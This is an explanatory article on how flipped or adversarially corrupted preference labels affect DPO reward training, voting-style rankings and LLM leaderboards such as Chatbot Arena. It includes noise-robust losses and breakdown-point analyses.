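| Study and measure | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues: reward accuracy on pairs of handwritten digits | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
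| Nishimori and colleagues: DPO win rate against reference answers, Anthropic HH | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Luo and colleagues: DPO win rate against DPO trained on clean labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Xu and colleagues: DPO accuracy on HH Golden, flips tied to features of the pair | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |

The language models in the second row held up well after training for one epoch, so they saw each comparison only once. The digit network in the first row trained for a hundred epochs on 10,000 pairs. Its accuracy is within about a percentage point of r + (1 − 2r) × 89.8%, which is what we would expect if its verdicts flipped as often as its training labels. The network probably memorised individual labels instead of averaging over similar pairs, which would have prevented the errors from cancelling.

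For the last row, Xu and colleagues chose which labels to reverse by features such as answer length rather than at random, so similar pairs tended to flip together. Accuracy stayed close to 100% minus the flip rate throughout, as if DPO had learned the reversals as a rule and applied it to new pairs.

### Losses that correct for flips

Developers who expect flips can change the training loss. Let d be the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's. The ordinary loss is ℓ(d) = −log σ(d), and reversing the label would make it ℓ(−d).

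Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

(1 − r) ℓ(d) + r ℓ(−d)

Mixing in reversed labels at rate r, as cDPO does, stops a single label from pushing the gap past ln((1 − r)/r), or 1.39 at r = 0.2. But if the labels already contain random flips, also at rate r, the mixing acts like a second round of flips. The lead then shrinks to (1 − 2r)² of its original size, or 36% at r = 0.2. This may be why cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, where their win rates with 20% of labels flipped were 36.6% and 41.7%, respectively.

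Robust DPO (rDPO), introduced by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, subtracts the reversed loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

[(1 − r) ℓ(d) − r ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2r)

This works because the ℓ(−d) terms cancel when the bracket is averaged over the two possible labels, where d is the gap in favor of the true winner. With probability 1 − r the label is intact, and the bracket is (1 − r)ℓ(d) − rℓ(−d). With probability r it has flipped, and the bracket is (1 − r)ℓ(−d) − rℓ(d). The weighted average is (1 − 2r)ℓ(d), so dividing by 1 − 2r gives the loss on clean labels.

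In the running example, this correction turns the expected 530 to 470 back into 550 to 450. That restores the size of A's lead, but A was ahead even without it. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with linear rewards and random flips. The correction reduced the error in the fitted weights, relative to the size of the true weights, from 0.632 to 0.406, but the angle between the fitted and true weights stayed at 0.383. Verdicts in a linear model depend only on the direction of the weights, so on average the correction did not make them more accurate.

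The correction also requires the right flip rate. When Luo and colleagues simulated data with no flips, using rDPO with a nonzero flip rate raised the error to 0.445, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO. Results on language models are mixed even when rDPO is given the true rate. With 20% of comparisons flipped, it raised the win rate from 41.7% to 46.6% in an experiment by Luo and colleagues, but made no real difference in one by Nishimori and colleagues.

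Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu and colleagues, gives each pair its own flip rate ε. If the model gives the recorded label probability p before any flipping, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The bracketed term is the earlier formula for p′, so the loss compares the recorded labels with what the model predicts after flips. The methods differ most on labels that contradict the model. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap towards the recorded label when the flip rate is 0.2.

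| Probability the model gives the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

FA-DPO gives little weight to a label that the model finds very unlikely, while rDPO gives it even more weight than DPO does. rDPO also keeps training towards a label after the model already favours the labelled response, so nothing in the loss stops a network that can fit each label separately from widening the gap between the two responses. If FA-DPO estimates that a pair's flip rate is above one half, it trains the model towards the opposite label.

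FA-DPO estimates each flip rate by logistic regression on features such as answer length, and alternates between updating these estimates and training the language model. The rates don't have to be known in advance, but the features must predict them. At 40% flips on HH Golden, FA-DPO's accuracy was 98.8%, against 58.6% for DPO. This test favored FA-DPO because a logistic model had also generated the flips, partly from answer length. The estimates also need a warm-up phase. Without one, accuracy at 20% flips fell from 98.6% to 85.0% in one configuration. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, FA-DPO's accuracy at 40% flips was 19 points above DPO's, but its win rate was only about 5 points higher.

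Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating the flip rate r by using a symmetric loss, for which ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is a constant K. If the average loss on clean labels is R, random flips change it to (1 − r)R + r(K − R), which equals (1 − 2r)R + rK. For any r below one half, the scores that minimise R also minimise this new average. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on the digit pairs was 86.8% for the ramp loss, which is symmetric, and 73.9% for the logistic loss. However, symmetric losses recover only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between them.

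Other methods try to identify the flipped labels during training. Luo and colleagues give every comparison a weight between 0 (reversed) and 1 (trusted), and lower the weight when the model's prediction disagrees with the label. They also prove a limit on any such method. Even if the true score gap d is known and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the best guess from one label about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 45% for a gap of 0.2 and 12% for a gap of 2. Identifying every flip among n labels requires gaps of about log n. For 20,000 labels, people would have to prefer the better answer 99.995% of the time.

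In their language-model experiment, the method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Its win rate still stayed between 53% and 55% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied. It did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would have. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added, so much of their advantage probably comes from something other than finding the wrong labels.

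## Flips chosen by an adversary: how much corruption a ranking can bear

When flips are random, enough data will protect a verdict between two items at any flip rate below one half. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can reverse the verdict with a much smaller share, and collecting more data doesn't raise that share. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the adversary can put B ahead by flipping slightly more than p − ½ of all the labels, all of them wins for A. In the 550 to 450 example, p − ½ is 5%, and it would still be 5% at 550,000 to 450,000.

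Statisticians call the smallest share of corrupted data that can spoil an estimate its breakdown point, which depends on what counts as spoiling. Flipping just over 5% of the labels reverses the verdict. Under the traditional definition, however, the estimate must become infinite, which happens only if one item wins every comparison. Flipping all 450 of B's wins, or 45% of the labels, requires the fewest flips to do this.

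### The margin of victory in elections

The equivalent count in voting research is the margin of victory, which *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) defines as the smallest number of votes that must change to change the outcome. Suppose one candidate beats every rival head to head and leads the closest one by Δ votes. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) shows that the candidate loses this position if ⌊Δ/2⌋ + 1 voters swap the two in their rankings, which is the same as the flip count for two items.

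In most of this literature a vote is a full ranking of the candidates, so changing one ballot can reverse many pairs at once. Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, instead count single pairwise results and assume that every pair meets equally often. One of the rules they study, Borda's, ranks items by total wins. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking on such balanced data, so their margin of victory for the top item under Borda is also the number of flips needed to remove it from first place in the fit. In their example, four items meet ten times per pair and the top item wins 21 of its 30 comparisons. Reversing three of its wins over one rival, or 5% of the 60 results, removes it from first place. Under Split Cycle, a rule that discards the weakest majority in every cycle, two reversals are enough, so the number of flips needed depends on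 the ranking rule as well as the data.

In *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, Xia (2012) showed how the number of vote changes a manipulator needs grows with the number of voters n. If the set of candidates is fixed and each ballot is an independent draw from the same distribution, then with high probability that number is zero, on the order of √n, on the order of n, or infinite because the manipulator's goal is impossible. The result covers almost all common voting rules.

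With two items, the number of flips needed to change the winner grows in proportion to the number of votes, n, if people prefer one item, and to √n if they are indifferent. If people prefer A 55% of the time, a million votes give a flip count of about 50,000. If they are indifferent, chance still produces a winner, but the lead averages only about 800 votes and the flip count about 400, or 0.04% of the labels. With 1,000 votes, the flip count would average about 13, or 1.3% of the labels, so the share of labels needed to overturn a chance winner shrinks as votes are added.

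### Corrupted links that leave no trace

With more items, the damage an adversary can do also depends on the comparison graph. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, asked how much corruption there can be before an analyst can no longer recover the true scores. Their adversary knows the true scores and all the honest data, and can change the win rate recorded on a link, delete links or add false ones. Its budget is the number of links it corrupts, rather than the number of labels it flips. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons per pair, so an honest link shows the exact true win rate.

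Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the true scores can be identified if and only if every division of the items into two groups has more honest links than corrupted ones between the groups.

Their example has five items and seven links: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–4, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5. Each item's strength is e raised to its score, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength. The adversary wants to promote items 1 and 2, and only three links (1–3, 1–4 and 2–4) connect them to the rest. On each of these links, the adversary multiplies the odds in favor of item 1 or 2 by 3.5. This raises item 1's win rate against items 3 and 4 from 33% to 64%, and item 2's against item 4 from 50% to 78%.

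| Item | True strength | Fitted strength after the corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 21 | 12 |

The weakest item is now second and the strongest is third. The strength ratios within each group haven't changed, so the four untouched links fit the false strengths as well as the true ones. All seven links are perfectly consistent with one another, so the data contain no sign of tampering.

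The adversary could prevent recovery with even less corruption, by falsifying just one of the seven links. Item 5 has only two links, so if one is false, they imply different scores for item 5. An analyst can see the conflict but can't tell which link is correct.

Honest links need a majority across every division for the same reason. If half the links across a division are corrupted, they can all fit one false set of scores while the honest half fits the true set, and we can't tell which set is true. A strict honest majority across every division prevents this, because two different sets of scores can't both fit most of the links across every division. To see why, we can group items together when both sets give the same gap between them. A link leaving a group fits at most one of the two sets, so they can't both fit most of the links that leave it.

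### Sparse cuts and the one-quarter threshold

An adversary therefore needs to corrupt few links to attack a sparse cut, which is a division that few links cross. Suppose two groups have 50 items each, with a link between every pair inside a group, and each item also has exactly one link to an item in the other group. Only 50 of the graph's 2,500 links connect the groups. Corrupting 25 of those 50, or 1% of all links, makes it impossible to recover how the groups compare, although no item has more than one corrupted link among its 50. Agarwal and colleagues found that two real datasets of comparisons, GIF and YouTube, contain divisions where one corrupted link is enough.

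Random comparison graphs, in which every pair of items has the same chance of a link, rarely have sparse cuts once each item has on the order of log n links, where n is the number of items. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for these graphs, the true scores can almost certainly be identified if the adversary can corrupt less than a quarter of each item's links, but that an adversary with a limit above a quarter can almost certainly prevent this.

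The one-quarter figure comes from splitting the items in half. About half of each item's links cross to the other half, and corrupting half of those uses a quarter of the item's links. In a smaller group, a larger share of each item's links lead outside the group, so an adversary must corrupt a larger share of them to cut the group off.

Below the threshold, only the true scores fit more than three quarters of every item's links. A false set can fit close to three quarters, so a ranking that agrees with most of the data on every item may still be wrong.

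The limit on each item matters as much as the quarter. With 100 items and about 50 links each, an adversary free to concentrate on one item could hide that item's true score by corrupting 25 of the 2,500 links.

### Finding corrupted links with cycles

These results show when the true scores can be identified, but not how to find them. Checking every division of the items would take too long, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a filter that checks cycles instead. On an uncorrupted link, the odds that u beats v equal u's strength divided by v's. Multiplying the odds around a cycle of such links cancels every strength, so the product must be 1.

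In the five-item example, suppose the adversary corrupts only the 1–3 link. Item 1's odds against item 3 are then 7/4, item 3's odds against item 4 are 1, and item 4's odds against item 1 are 2. The product is 3.5 instead of 1, so at least one of the three links is false. If the adversary also corrupts the 1–4 link as before, item 4's odds against item 1 become 4/7 and the product returns to 1.

The filter gives each link a suspicion between 0 and 1. The suspicions must add up to at least 1 around every short cycle whose product is clearly wrong, and their total over any item's links must stay below a set share of the number of those links. Linear programming finds the smallest total suspicion that meets these conditions. The filter then deletes the most suspicious links and fits the scores to the rest.

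This method's proven tolerance is far below one quarter. The guarantee holds when the corrupted share of each item's links is at most log(d)/(125 log n), where n is the number of items and d is the average number of links per item. This limit is never more than 0.8%. With 1,000 items and 100 links each, it is about 0.5%, which is less than one link per item.

The filter did much better than this in experiments. On 50 simulated items with 5% to 25% of each item's links corrupted, its error stayed flat until corruption became too heavy, while the errors of two standard methods rose steadily. *Cycle-Sync* (2025) applies the same principle to finding camera positions from the directions between pairs of cameras, where false directions tend to be inconsistent around triangles.

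### Corrupting a link is different from flipping a label

To compare these thresholds with flip counts, we must convert links into labels. If each of the seven links in the example had 100 comparisons, the adversary would have to flip about 30 labels on each of the 1–3 and 1–4 links and 28 on the 2–4 link. These flips would corrupt three of the seven links (43%) but only about 88 of the 700 labels (13%).

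If an adversary spreads the flips out, changing 2% of the labels on every link, then every link is corrupted and the theorem guarantees nothing. But each win rate moves by only two percentage points, so a verdict based on a direct 60–40 record would survive.

The assumption of many comparisons per pair matters just as much. Reward data normally has one label per pair, so each pair's observed win rate is 0% or 100%. The odds are then zero or infinite, and multiplying them around a cycle can't reveal a false label. The one-quarter threshold therefore isn't an estimate of how many bad labels a reward model can withstand.

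### Malicious voters

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, studied an adversary who controls voters instead of links. Honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Malicious voters can coordinate and answer however they like, and they know the true scores, the honest votes, the comparison graph and the ranking algorithm. They can't choose which pairs to judge, because the analyst assigns these in advance.

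Suppose honest voters choose A with probability p, and a share f of the voters are malicious and always choose B. A's share of the recorded wins falls to (1 − f)p, so B takes the lead once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p).

| A's share of honest votes | Labels an adversary must flip to reach a tie | Voters who must be malicious to reach a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 9% |
| 70% | 20% | 29% |
| 90% | 40% | 44% |
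| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is higher for contested pairs because some of the malicious voters would have chosen B anyway. It is also far below one half for close contests. In the earlier model by Suh and colleagues, by contrast, voters who reverse their own honest answers have to make up half the crowd before they change any verdict.

Datar and colleagues tested this strategy against Rank Centrality, a standard method that scores items using a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. With 200 simulated items, the fitted ranking had almost no correlation with the true one when about 30% of the voters were malicious. The better item in a pair would have won about 69% of the honest votes on average, and for that rate the formula predicts a similar figure, 28%.

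A better algorithm can tolerate more malicious voters, but never as many as half. Datar and colleagues proved this by comparing two cases. In the first, the honest half of the voters follows one set of scores while the malicious half votes according to another. In the second, everyone votes the same way, but the honest and malicious halves are swapped. Any algorithm sees the same votes in both cases and gives the same answer, so if the two sets of scores are far apart, that answer must be badly wrong in at least one case.

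In theory, their own algorithm works as long as fewer than half the voters are malicious. It has a group of voters compare one item with many others, adds up each voter's answers in many different combinations, and looks for voters whose totals are far from the median. If there are more of these voters than chance would explain, it removes them.

In practice the guarantee is weak. With the thresholds used in the proof, the fast version can't remove any voter until there are more than 10²¹ items, so Datar and colleagues used looser rules in their experiments. Against malicious voters who all followed the same random order, the filtered ranking had about half the error of Rank Centrality. The method also requires a record of who gave each label and many answers from each person about the same items.

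### Choosing the pairs but not the answers

A weaker adversary can influence which pairs people compare but cannot change their answers. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) considers an adversary who sees a random comparison graph and adds links to it. These links may make the ranking worse, even though the answers they add are honest.

*Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) explains that methods such as Rank Centrality depend on how quickly a random walk spreads over the comparison graph, and that adding a link can slow it down. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when chess players mostly face opponents from their own country. Lee and colleagues proved good error bounds for the ordinary method only if the walk still spreads quickly, and proposed reweighting the links when it doesn't.

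In October 2026, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, proved that reweighting is unnecessary. Their adversary is stronger, since it sees the first round of results and may even know the true scores before choosing more pairs. Both maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality still have a maximum error of at most order

κ log^(3/2)(n) / √λ

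Here κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, and λ is the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, which is low when the graph has a sparse cut. Adding comparisons never lowers λ, so it can't weaken this bound. The theorem assumes the adversary chooses the extra pairs before seeing their results, so it doesn't cover someone who collects comparisons and reports only the favorable ones.

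Connectivity matters more than the number of comparisons. Yang and Ma resampled Chatbot Arena votes on 30 language models in two ways, each with 1,650 comparisons and the same number per model. One design mostly repeated comparisons within groups of three models, and the other spread them over random pairs. The median λ was 8 for the first and 95 for the second, and the second gave more accurate scores. The error bound and the true-score theorem of Agarwal and colleagues both give better guarantees for designs without sparse cuts, even though they assume adversaries with very different powers.

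### How far a given budget can move a whole ranking

A ranking of many items can fail slightly or completely, so one breakdown point can't describe it. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, use a breakdown function instead. For each amount of damage δ, it gives the smallest share of the data an adversary must change to do at least that much damage:

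ε*(δ) = the smallest ε for which changing a share ε of the data can reverse at least a share δ of the pairs

Each voter here gives a full ranking. The adversary knows the whole distribution of honest rankings and can replace any of them, up to the budget. It attacks Kemeny's median, the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs on average.

Suppose 51% of voters rank four items A, B, C, D and the other 49% rank them A, B, D, C. Kemeny's median is A, B, C, D. Changing slightly more than 1% of the ballots puts D above C, which reverses one of the six pairs. Putting B above A requires changing more than half the ballots, because every voter ranks A above B. The breakdown function is therefore low for δ up to 1/6 and much higher beyond that.

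In one example with four items, Goibert and colleagues show that changing less than 5% of the distribution can reverse more than half the pairs. If voters are almost evenly divided over every pair, a small change can even reverse the whole ranking. These percentages are shares of ballots, and replacing one ballot that ranks four items can reverse six comparisons, so they aren't directly comparable with shares of flipped labels.

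Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, give a lower bound on the breakdown function that applies to many voting rules. They represent each ballot as a vector, average the vectors, and measure the distance r that the average can move without changing the ranking. To change the ranking, an adversary must corrupt at least a share r/(2M) of the voters, where M is the length of the longest ballot vector.

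The limit is safe, but it can be well below the corruption a ranking can withstand. For the 550 to 450 example under Borda's rule, the limit is 1.6%, but the true figure is 5%. In simulations with 3,000 voters and seven items, rankings also withstood much more corruption than the limit guarantees. However, Le Caillec and colleagues chose the corrupted voters at random, and a real adversary could pick the ones whose ballots mattered most. The researchers suspect that computing the exact breakdown function is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known algorithm would be fast on every large case.

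### Letting close items tie

Much of this fragility comes from forcing an order on items that voters can barely separate, so Goibert and colleagues allow ties. Their method, Downward Merge, starts from Kemeny's median and a threshold θ, and merges items into a tied group only if the votes on every pair in the group are within θ of an even split.

The order of merging matters because two items can each be close to a third without being close to each other. In the paper's example, voters prefer B to C 52% of the time, C to D 51% of the time, and B to D 70% of the time. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, B can tie with C or C with D, but the three can't all tie. Downward Merge starts with the widest group the threshold allows. Merging the closest items first can never produce some of the valid groupings, whatever the threshold.

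With two items and θ at 5 percentage points, the 550 to 450 result becomes a tie. To rank B above A, an adversary must push A's share below 45%, which takes 101 flips instead of 51. Reversing any strict verdict takes flips to more than 2θ of the labels, because the adversary must move the result across the whole tie range. Turning a strict verdict into a tie, or a tie into a strict verdict, can still take a single flip.

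In tests on four items, Goibert and colleagues found large gains in robustness with little loss of accuracy when voters were divided over neighboring items, and similar gains for randomly generated preferences. They found no gain when voters nearly all agreed or were almost evenly split on everything. Part of the gain depends on how they measure damage, since one of their measures doesn't count breaking a tie as damage. Setting the threshold θ to 50 percentage points stops an adversary from reversing anything, but it makes the ranking useless because every item ties with every other.

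## Finding the few comparisons that hold up a real ranking

A breakdown point measures how much corruption a ranking method can tolerate in general. For an existing leaderboard, an analyst can look for the specific votes that keep one model above another.

Testing every small set of votes would take too long. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) gives the example of a dataset with 400 points, where checking every way to drop four takes more than a billion refits, or 33 years at one second each. For a leaderboard with 57,477 votes, there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to drop 57 of them, or 0.1%. Many of these sets have the same effect on the scores, but there are still far too many different ones to test.

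### Sorting votes by influence

Broderick and colleagues developed a shortcut for use in economics. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, they found that one of 16,500 observations determined whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits.

Broderick and colleagues' method estimates how much dropping each data point would change the result. It assumes that the effects of several drops add up, so the most damaging set of ten points is the ten with the largest individual effects. Sorting the points by effect finds this set without a search through subsets. They call the predicted change the approximate maximum influence perturbation.

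Huang and colleagues apply this to the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take two models with close scores and estimate how far dropping each vote would move the gap between them.
3. Drop the votes that do most to close the gap, taking enough of them for the estimate to change sign.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

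In the earlier example with three answers, A led B by 0.140. Dropping one of A's wins over B narrows the gap by about 0.0131, compared with 0.0092 for one of C's wins over B and 0.0042 for one of A's wins over C. The method therefore selects A's wins over B. Since 0.140/0.0131 is 10.7, it drops eleven of them, and an exact refit confirms that B then ranks first.

A top-five list changes only if a model on the list falls below a model outside it. With 64 models, there are 5 × 59 = 295 pairs with one model on the list and one outside it. Huang and colleagues check the closest pair first and stop when they find a reversal. They may drop votes on any models, not just those between the two in the pair. For a dataset of about 50,000 votes, checking the top place and the top five took less than three minutes on a laptop.

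### A reversal is certain, but a failed search proves nothing

The approximation is only a way to choose which votes to drop. If refitting without those votes changes the order, that result holds however rough the approximation was. Huang and colleagues ran the search on nine datasets, and in all nine, refitting without the chosen votes changed the leader.

A small set of votes that would change the ranking if dropped may exist even when the search finds none. Two votes can support the same score, so dropping either one changes little but dropping both changes a lot. Statisticians call this masking, and a method that scores votes one at a time can miss it. Each published number is therefore an upper bound on the smallest number of drops needed.

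Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search on seven of the same datasets and also looked for flips. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the leader. A dash means Oyarhoseini and colleagues did not test the dataset.

| Ranking | Comparisons | Drops, Huang and colleagues | Share dropped | Drops, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
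|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 50 | 25 |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | – | – |
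| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | – | – |
| ATP tennis, ten players | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 | 46 |

Small differences between the two teams' drop counts may come from details of the fit. Those details are unlikely to explain the gap between 179 and 18 on Webdev Arena, where the second search probably missed a much smaller set.

Lower places on Chatbot Arena can be even less secure than the top one. Huang and colleagues had to drop only one vote to change which models were in the top ten, and only one to change the top twenty. It took three dropped votes to change the top five and 29 to change the top three.

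### The two votes that decided first place

The top two models in the Chatbot Arena data were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. In both decisive votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model. One voter had asked how to write Python classes that people can install with pip, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b. Huang and colleagues rank that model 43rd in one part of their paper and 22nd in another. The other voter had asked for challenging C++ projects to list on a student's CV, and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th.

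The paper also contradicts itself about which version of GPT-4 led before the votes were dropped. The 1106 version must have led at first, which is the order given in the appendix on the dropped votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that the 0125 version started in first place and lost it, which can't be right because removing a model's losses never lowers its score relative to another model's.

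The confusion may come from an earlier version of the paper, which left out ties. In that analysis the 0125 version led, and dropping nine of the 39,716 votes put the 1106 version ahead. The later analysis counts a tie as half a win for each model, which was enough to swap the top two without dropping any decisive votes.

Both decisive votes look like mistakes. Vicuna's answer broke off mid-sentence, and many of StripedHyena's suggestions weren't specific to C++. Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's higher both times. In MIT News' *Study* (2026), Broderick suggests that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

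But a search for influential votes to drop tends to select upsets, which look like mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a strong model should occasionally lose to a weak one, and the 1106 version probably had some surprising losses too. Deleting only the 0125 version's losses would bias the ranking in its favor.

These two votes aren't unique either. The fit doesn't use the prompts, so dropping any other loss by the 0125 version to Vicuna-13b would have had the same effect as dropping the one about Python.

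Some influential votes don't look like mistakes. In the earlier analysis, five votes kept Qwen1.5-72b-chat in the top five. All were wins over GPT-4-1106-preview, and Huang and colleagues judged the competing answers similar in content and style.

### From drops to flips

To first order, flipping a vote has at least as much effect as dropping it, so the drop counts are also approximate upper bounds on the flip counts. For Chatbot Arena's top place, the bound holds exactly, because flipping the two decisive votes would turn two of the 0125 version's losses into wins, which must put it further ahead than dropping them did. Changing the top place in the fit by Huang and colleagues therefore takes at most two flips, although Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed three in theirs.

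Between evenly matched models, flipping one vote has about the same effect as dropping two, which matches the results for MT-bench (46 flips versus 92 drops), Vision Arena (25 versus 50) and tennis (3 versus 6). Flipping has less of an advantage over dropping when the votes are upsets.

The flip counts in the table are also upper bounds. On Vision Arena, for example, the search that found 25 flips also found 50 drops, though 28 drops were enough, so the smallest number of flips may well be below 25.

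The votes that matter for a close pair usually involve at least one of its two models. In every ranking change Huang and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, each dropped vote included at least one of the models that swapped places. This happens because, in the electrical picture, when current runs between two models in a well-connected network, most of the voltage drop occurs near those two, and the other models sit at similar voltages. Reversing a vote between two of the others therefore barely changes the gap between the pair.

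Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that the most influential votes to flip on Chatbot Arena were often between closely matched models whose opponents varied widely. Votes on pairs that met often were not consistently more influential.

### Noisy votes or nearly equal models?

Huang and colleagues see these results as a warning because people use a leaderboard to predict which model will do best on their own tasks, but its votes aren't a random sample of those tasks. If two votes decide the leader, a slightly different group of voters could have put another model first. In the slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, they treat a finding as questionable if dropping less than 1% of the data would overturn it.

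The other explanation is that the top two models were almost equally good, so a few votes should be enough to swap them. The Chatbot Arena results support this. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving GPT-4-1106-preview, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of two. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, it required dropping 63.

Random drops give further evidence that Chatbot Arena's leader was barely ahead. Dropping 1% of the votes at random, or about 575, changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials. On the other eight datasets, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials. Random drops still had much less effect than chosen ones, since dropping two chosen votes was enough to change Chatbot Arena's leader.

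The basketball result also shows that a ranking can be fragile without careless voting. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, even though game results aren't decided by votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the best teams are closely matched.

A tie would describe the data for the two versions of GPT-4 better than either order. Someone choosing between them would lose little by picking the wrong one, at least for tasks like those on Chatbot Arena. But a tie would give a company much weaker grounds for advertising its model as number one.

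A tie at the top doesn't make the whole ranking unreliable. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 flips to disrupt the full ranking of 64 models on Chatbot Arena. They measured the change with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. τ fell only to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. On the small tennis dataset, 30 flips brought τ close to zero, so about half of the pairs changed order.

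Still, near-equality isn't enough to dismiss the warning entirely, because 63 votes were enough to change Chatbot Arena's leader even with four close rivals removed. Sixty-three people who share an unusual taste or all ask about the same programming language could plausibly be missing from one sample of voters and present in the next.

The 1% rule exaggerates this danger for a leaderboard with many models, because most of the votes provide little information about the top two. Sixty-three votes are 0.11% of the total, but 3.5% of the roughly 1,800 votes that the average model took part in. Adding hundreds of votes between weak models would lower the 0.11% figure without making the leader any less secure.

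More votes don't necessarily remove a ranking's sensitivity to a few comparisons. Broderick and colleagues show that the share of data needed to overturn a result depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data, a ratio that doesn't improve as the dataset grows. They found fragile results even when the statistical model was correct and there were no gross outliers. They advise keeping such results but being more cautious about applying them to other populations.

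Even when a ranking reports ties, dropping a few comparisons can also change which models are in the tied group. Chatbot Arena lets models with overlapping confidence intervals share a place, and Huang and colleagues changed the group in first place by dropping 29 comparisons.

### Why MT-bench is harder to overturn

MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions, many testing reasoning or mathematics, and the human votes came from 58 experts, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think better questions and better labelers explain why changing the leader required dropping 92 votes. They also saw far fewer ties than on Chatbot Arena, which suggests the questions separated the models more clearly.

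Part of MT-bench's apparent advantage comes from its small size. The share of votes that had to be dropped was almost 800 times as large as on Chatbot Arena, but the number dropped was only 46 times as large. The remaining factor of 17 comes from Chatbot Arena's larger dataset. The tennis data has no expert labelers, and only six matches had to be dropped, but those six made up 2.2% of the data, close to MT-bench's 2.7%.

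The difference between 92 drops and two is still large, probably in large part because the gap between the top two models is wider on MT-bench. In the earlier analysis without ties, MT-bench's leader, GPT-4, won 62.75% of its direct contests with the runner-up, Claude-v1, while Chatbot Arena's leader won 55.17% against its runner-up. Across both platforms, Huang and colleagues found that pairs with smaller score gaps generally took fewer drops to reverse.

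But the direct record alone is a poor guide to how easily the order changes. When an AI model judged the MT-bench answers, the leader won only 51.72% of its direct contests with the runner-up. Changing their order still required dropping 27 of the 2,180 votes, compared with nine of the 39,716 human votes on Chatbot Arena. The score gap also depends on results against other opponents. The number of flips can't be predicted from that gap alone, because it also depends on the amount of data behind the gap and the connections between the two models.

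Expert labelers could make a ranking more robust, since fewer random errors would leave wider gaps between the models' scores. Comparing MT-bench with Chatbot Arena can't show how much this matters, because the two datasets differ in their models and questions as well as their labelers. A fair test would have experts and ordinary users judge the same answers.

### Adding votes from outside

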